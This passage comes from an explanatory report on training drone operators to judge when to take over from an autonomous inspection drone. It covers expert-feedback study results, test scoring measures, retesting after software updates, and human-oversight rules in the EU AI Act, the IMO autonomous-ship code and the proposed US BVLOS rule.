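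Klein and Borders report three tests of the method. In each, the researchers scored trainees' choices by how closely they matched the panel's. Hintze's test used a different scoring scale from the two military tests.

| Trainees | Length of training | Final score with expert feedback | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 recently promoted fire officers | One day | 86.9 | 73.6 for those without feedback |
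| About 60 Marines | 3 hours | 59% | 44% for those without feedback |
| 30 soldiers | 47 minutes | 58% | 48% for the same soldiers on their first scenario |

The Marines who received feedback matched the panel 15 percentage points more often than the others, or about half a decision per scenario, since each scenario had three or four decision points. Eight of the 29 who received feedback matched the panel less closely on the last scenario than on the first. The soldiers' improvement is weaker evidence because they had no comparison group. They also all did the scenarios in the same order, so the last one may have been easier.

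A high score shows good judgment only if the panel has good judgment. For the military scenarios, the researchers wanted to teach Marines to gain civilians' trust, so they excluded the five of their eight experts whose answers did not reflect that approach. They had reason to, since those five had little experience of working cooperatively with civilians, but the Marines' scores then measured agreement with three people chosen partly for their views. Klein and Borders, who both worked for the company ShadowBox, acknowledge that they do not know how agreement with the panel translates into performance on the job.

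The drone company could choose its panel more objectively by putting its experienced operators through the simulator and selecting those whose estimates come closest to the measured success rates. Seniority would be a less reliable guide, since dermatologists with more than five years' experience were hardly more accurate than less experienced ones.

Klein and Borders also describe a video version of ShadowBox in which trainees click on anything they think is important, then compare the time and place of their clicks with the experts'. This version would suit cues such as steering corrections, because it would show trainees how much sooner an expert notices them.

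### Scoring the trainees

The final test should use scenarios that trainees have not seen, or they could pass by remembering the answers. It should also give no feedback until the end. For the drone operators, four measures cover most of what the test needs to assess.

To score calibration, trainers compare a trainee's average estimate with the drone's measured success rate in each condition. For resolution, they can use a ratio:

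resolution score = (estimate for ordinary missions − estimate near the limit) / (true rate for ordinary missions − true rate near the limit).

A score of 1 is ideal, 0 means the trainee does not distinguish the conditions, and a score above 1 means the trainee exaggerates the difference.

Warning time is how long before a failure the trainee takes over. Trainers can find out when the drone would have failed by replaying the mission in the simulator without the takeover. A takeover is needless if the drone does better than a person in those conditions. Trainers should judge this by the conditions, not by the outcome. Near the limit, the operator has an 80% chance of success and the drone has 50%, so taking over is right even on the half of missions that the drone would have completed.

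The next table shows how three imaginary trainees might do on 30 ordinary scenarios and ten near the limit, meaning gusts with repeated corrections. The last row applies their takeover rates to 6,000 real missions.

| | Too trusting | Accurate | Too wary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate for ordinary missions (true rate 99.9%) | 99.9% | 99.5% | 70% |
| Estimate near the limit (true rate 50%) | 90% | 55% | 50% |
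| Resolution score | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| Takeovers near the limit | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Needless takeovers | 0 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Typical warning time | 6 seconds | 12 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Expected failures in 6,000 missions | 19.2 | 16.5 | 47.8 |

The drone would fail about 21 times if nobody took over. The accurate trainee takes over on 27 of the 30 missions near the limit. Each takeover raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points, so together they prevent 8.1 failures. The trainee also takes over on about 398 ordinary missions. Each of these takeovers lowers the chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, so together they add 3.6 failures. Someone who took over on only the 30 missions near the limit would have 12 failures.

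The overly wary trainee recognises every limit and gives the most warning, but has more than twice as many failures as someone who never touches the controls. A trainer who counted only caught failures would give this trainee the top mark.

Thirty ordinary scenarios are too few to measure the rate of needless takeovers well. Two in 30 is consistent with a true rate of about 1% to 22%, or about 50 to 1,300 needless takeovers in 6,000 missions. The company could get a better estimate by counting takeovers in everyday work, which includes many more ordinary missions.

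Important differences are also easy to miss in percentages when a system is very reliable. An operator who thinks the drone completes 98.5% of ordinary missions is only 1.4 percentage points too low, but on that belief it would be logical to take over every time, because people complete 99% by hand. Trainers may get more useful answers by asking operators how many missions in 1,000 they expect to fail.

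### Retesting

Nobody has established how long operators remember the limits they have practised recognising, so the company would have to set its own schedule. It could retest everyone after a month, then retrain those who fail and wait longer before retesting those who pass. Some of these tests should happen while operators are busy with other work, since people who know a system's limits can still fail to monitor it.

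After a software update, some of what operators have learned about the system may no longer be true. Before releasing the update, engineers can run the old and new versions through the same scenarios and pick out those where the results differ. If the results differ in 20 of 400 scenarios, operators can practise all 20 in half a day. The trainer should mix in a few scenarios where the results are the same, so that operators also learn which of their old rules still hold.

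Experienced operators may need this practice more than newcomers. Klein and Borders describe a theory by Klein and Baxter that experts hold on to their understanding of a situation until something like a failure makes them re-examine it. If the theory is right, experts will change their habits more after a scenario in which their old rule leads to a mistake than after a written notice about an update.

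### What training cannot replace

In six of the drone company's 21 failures, gusts and repeated corrections did not occur together, so practice at recognising that combination would not have prevented them. For these cases, the drone needs its own safeguards, such as a sensor that stops it when it gets too close to a cable.

The company should not depend on operators to remember and watch for a cue that software can detect reliably. If the company knows a cue well enough to teach it, engineers may be able to program the drone to respond to it. For example, the drone could sound an alarm, or move away from the cables, whenever it makes repeated corrections in gusty weather. This would be more precise than banning flights in gusts, which would cancel 616 missions to prevent 16 failures. Operators would still need training for signs that the drone cannot sense, such as a crane starting to move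 nearby, and for times when the alarm fails.

Training also helps little if an operator has too much to watch. Suppose the corrections become visible 20 seconds before a failure and the operator needs five seconds to steer clear, leaving 15 seconds to notice them. An operator who looks at three drones in turn, for five seconds each, returns to each one every 15 seconds and will always look in time. With ten drones, the operator returns to each one every 50 seconds and has only a 30% chance of looking in time.

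According to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025), a proposed US rule for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight would bar companies from assigning a flight coordinator more aircraft than the coordinator can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions. The limit should be based on emergencies, because the same gusts can put several drones in trouble at once.

### What the rules require

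The European Union's AI Act originally required organisations that provide or use AI to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this duty from July 2026. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

The Act requires more for AI systems it classes as high-risk. In the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 14* requires providers to enable the people who oversee such a system to understand its "relevant capacities and limitations", detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and override or stop the system. *Article 26* requires organisations that use the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The 2026 amendment delayed these duties until 2 December 2027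 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

Neither article applies directly to AI in aircraft or in some other products that have their own safety laws, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the amendment, EU regulators must instead take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, into account when they write aviation rules for AI safety components.

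In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous ships, which is not mandatory. Crew who manage such a ship, on board or remotely, should be able to interpret the system's outputs, verify its decisions and override it, according to the Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026). The Nautical Institute's *Maritime Safety at the IMO* adds that, for now, existing training standards for seafarers may be considered for staff in remote operations centres.

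The proposed US drone rule would cover work like the power-line inspections, but it was still under government review when CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* described its progress after July 2026. Companies that need a certificate would have to develop a training programme, and an operations supervisor would have to ensure that staff were properly trained. Neither the supervisor nor the flight coordinators would need a pilot's certificate, according to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*.

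Regulators will also need a way to check whether operators understand a system's limits. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when an overseer understands those limits well enough to satisfy the AI Act. A simulator test could measure that understanding, but regulators would have to set a pass mark for each job.
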